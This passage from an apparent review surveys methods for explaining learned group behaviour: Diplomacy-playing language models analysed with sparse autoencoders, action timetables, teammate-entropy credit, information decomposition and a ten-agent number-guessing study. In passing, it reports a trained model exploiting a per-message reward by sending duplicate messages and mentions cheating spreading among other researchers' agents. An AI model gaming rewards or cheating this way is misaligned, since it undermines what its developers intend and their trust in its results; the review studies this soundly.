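Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and compete for territory. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model, Qwen3, to play for an individual reward. The model gained a point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it took and lost a point for each one it lost. Smaller terms in the reward included 0.02 points for each message sent in certain phases.

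The researchers fed transcripts of the games into a different model, Gemma 3, and used the autoencoder to analyse Gemma 3's activity rather than Qwen3's. The features therefore describe what Qwen3 wrote, not how it produced that text. The researchers looked for features that became more or less common over 25 training steps, and a language model grouped related ones.

Over training, the model increasingly adopted the persona of Napoleon and used royal titles. Late in training, it also sent more duplicate messages, which earned points, and wrote more duplicate diary entries, which did not. Keyword searches confirmed both increases. Yan and colleagues conclude that the rewarded habit spread to a similar, unrewarded action. That is plausible, but a general drift towards repetition would produce the same pattern.

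They tested their explanations in three ways. Three developers of the training environment rated how helpful each explanation was. Language models then read two short excerpts and guessed which came from later in training, with and without the explanation. Finally, 32 volunteers did the same task.

| Source of the explanation | Developers' rating (0 to 1) | Significantly helped language models | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
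|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries written by language models | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | Not tested |

The explanations that the developers rated highest were the least useful for telling early play from late play, partly because the excerpts were only 250 tokens (roughly 200 words) long, while the summaries often described strategies that develop over a whole game. The test also favoured the features because, for the language-model results in the table, Yan and colleagues chose one excerpt from places where the feature was active. A reader who has been told that imperial language comes late will do well if one excerpt was picked for its imperial language, even if such language is rare. The results for individual explanations are also imprecise, since each received about 15 volunteer responses.

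In another test, an untrained model played France with ten of the discovered behaviours added to its instructions. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, or by 14.2 per cent. Yan and colleagues report ten games in each condition and a significant difference ($t = 2.91$). But if the spreads they give (2.24 and 8.06) are standard deviations, ten games each would give

$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/10}} \approx 2.06$$

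which falls just short of the usual threshold. The published value would fit twenty games in each condition.

This method describes how behaviour changes during training, but it doesn't explain why the new behaviour earns reward or how the trained network produces it. Yan and colleagues did not apply it to flocking, and prey that output only a push and a turn produce no text for it to analyse. Training a sparse autoencoder on the activity of the prey's own network would come closer to explaining what the policy computes.

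### Explanations that agents can follow

A stricter test of an explanation is to let agents act on it. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) condensed recordings of trained teams into a timetable of joint actions, keeping the actions that enough agents performed in the same interval. Teams that followed the timetable won 93.2 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the original policies.

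The timetable therefore captured what the teams needed to do in that task. It describes the group's pattern but not what made each agent act. The method would be hard to apply to a flock, because a predator can approach from any direction at any time, so prey need rules for responding to it rather than a schedule. Wai and colleagues tested the method on other cooperative tasks.

### Crediting an action by its effect on teammates

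Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measure how one agent's action changes what its teammates are likely to do. In their example, two agents must reach a target, and a locked cell blocks the second agent's shortest route. The lock opens when the first agent steps on a key. This gives the second agent one more move, but its policy becomes more certain because most of the probability shifts to the newly opened route.

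Their method, called Intended Cooperation Values, uses the policies but needs no rewards. The agents choose their actions at the same time, and the program then carries them out one by one in a random order. After agent $i$'s action, it feeds the new situation to the policies of the agents that have not yet moved. Agent $i$'s credit is the total fall in their uncertainty:

$$\Delta_i = \sum_{j} \left[ H(\pi_j \mid s_{\text{before}}) - H(\pi_j \mid s_{\text{after}}) \right]$$

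where $H$ is entropy. A teammate that is equally likely to make any of four moves has an entropy of 2 bits. If agent $i$'s action changes the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy falls to 1.36 bits and agent $i$ earns 0.64. The program averages this over time steps and orders, much as a Shapley value does.

Shah and colleagues used empowerment as a reward, which grows with the variety of outcomes an agent controls. Selmonaj and colleagues instead give credit for narrowing a teammate's choices, arguing that committing to a good action can be worth more than keeping many options open.

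In a foraging game where all the agents had to surround an apple, one agent's move to the cell below the apple made the other agents' choices more certain and raised the critics' estimates of those agents' returns. In a game of tag, approaching predators also made the prey's choices more certain, presumably because it could do little but flee, but they lowered its expected return. The measure therefore shows that an action influenced other agents, but not whether it helped them.

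The game of tag is a pursuit like Li and colleagues', but Selmonaj and colleagues did not examine whether the prey flocked. Their measure comes closest to explaining how individual actions combine, because it measures how one agent's move affects the next agent's choice. It would need changes to work on Li and colleagues' prey, whose policy outputs a single action rather than the probabilities needed to calculate entropy.

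A companion measure compares what two agents would do in the same position. Prey that share a policy would always agree, so this measure would be uninformative for them. The method also assumes that agents see the whole situation, and the calculations need a lot of computing power in large groups.

### Information that only the group carries

Synergy is measured across the group as a whole. Suppose two prey animals move between the left and right halves of a square, switching sides at random moments but always at the same time. If they start on the same side they stay together, and otherwise they stay apart. One animal's current position doesn't help predict whether the two will be together a moment later, but the two positions combined determine it. This is the exclusive-or rule from logic, whose output depends on whether two inputs differ and can't be predicted from either input alone.

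Partial information decomposition separates this kind of information from others. It divides what two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ reveal about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, which each source provides on its own. $U_1$ and $U_2$ are unique information, which only the first or only the second source provides. $S$ is synergy, which the sources provide only together. For the two prey, $S$ is 1 bit and the other terms are zero. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) gives depth perception as an everyday example of synergy, since it requires both eyes. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues that a system's collective behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information.

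Calculating every part is difficult for a large group. *Reconciling emergences* (2020) proposes a simpler test, which uses a quantity $V$ that describes the whole group, such as its centre:

$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_i I(X_{i,t}; V_{t+1})$$

The first term measures how well the group quantity predicts its own future, and the sum measures how well the members predict that future one at a time. A positive score indicates synergy. If $V$ records whether the two prey are on the same side, the score is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$.

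A negative score is inconclusive, because the sum counts redundant information repeatedly. Suppose ten prey all head east or all head west, with equal probability, and never turn. Each animal's heading reveals the flock's next heading, so the score is $1 - 10 = -9$, even though the flock looks highly coordinated.

*Reconciling emergences* reports a test on ten of Reynolds's boids, with the flock's centre as $V$. The score was positive when the boids' tendency to avoid neighbours was moderate. When that tendency was weak, the score did not show synergy, mainly because redundancy had risen. The boids followed hand-written rules and had not learned to flock.

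### Ten language models guess a number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied these ideas to groups of ten agents running the language model GPT-4.1. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They did not know the others' guesses or how many others there were.

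Identical agents usually fail at this task. If the target is 123, they alternate between all guessing 12, which totals 120, and all guessing 13, which totals 130. To succeed, seven of the ten could guess 12 while the other three guess 13. The agents must therefore behave differently from one another while pursuing the same goal.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

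Agents that receive the same feedback tend to change their guesses together, which can look like coordination. Riedl controlled for this in several ways. Shuffling the guesses among the agents within each round broke any stable roles, and rearranging short blocks of rounds disrupted the link between the agents' guesses and what the group did later. Riedl also removed trends over time and, in some tests, subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that used binary search and ignored each other.

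In the simple test, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups gave results significant at the 5 per cent level, fewer than chance alone would produce. Combining all the groups gave a highly significant result, which suggests a slight effect spread over many groups. A separate measure of synergy between pairs of agents gave stronger results, but they depended on the controls.

| Measure | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
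|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Pair synergy, finer scale, time trend removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 0.000003 | p = 0.991 |
| Pair synergy, finer scale, simulated searchers subtracted | p = 0.999 | p = 0.896 | p = 0.025 |

The tests in the last two rows have opposite results on the same data. Riedl considers the last test stricter because it removes what agents would do without coordinating, and attributes the failure in the row above to sparse data. This argument is reasonable, but the conclusion reverses with the choice of control, so it needs confirmation on another task.

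The instruction to think about others made the group's behaviour more predictable from its members' guesses. However, the guesses of three agents predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them, so this was not synergy among all three. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Synergy alone did not predict success, although groups with both more synergy and more redundancy tended to do better.

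These agents were prompted rather than trained together, so their weights stayed fixed, as did those of Vaid's agents, among which cheating spread. Their goal was a group result instead of an individual reward. In the last condition, the instructions also told each agent to adjust its guess "to complement the group", which is the verbal equivalent of an aggregation incentive. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can steer coordination, but not that agents coordinate without being told to.

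### Synergy without interaction

Synergy measures describe how individual actions combine into a group pattern, but they don't explain what a policy computes or why the pattern benefits anyone. Riedl did not study flocks, and the test on boids did not involve learning. Animals that ignore each other can still produce synergy, which would be a problem when applying these measures to trained prey and is only partly a problem in the guessing game.

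Suppose two prey flee directly away from the same predator. One animal's position and heading show only that the predator is somewhere on a line behind it. The two animals' lines cross at the predator's position, and knowing that position helps predict where the flock's centre will move next. The two animals together can therefore provide information that neither provides alone, even though neither responds to the other.

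A control like Riedl's could separate this from real interaction. An experimenter would record many runs in which the predators follow the same fixed path, and assemble artificial flocks by taking each prey animal from a different run. These flocks would preserve each animal's response to the predators but remove any response to the other prey. If the synergy were just as high in the artificial flocks, the shared predators would be enough to explain it. If it were clearly lower, the prey in the original runs must have been responding to each other.
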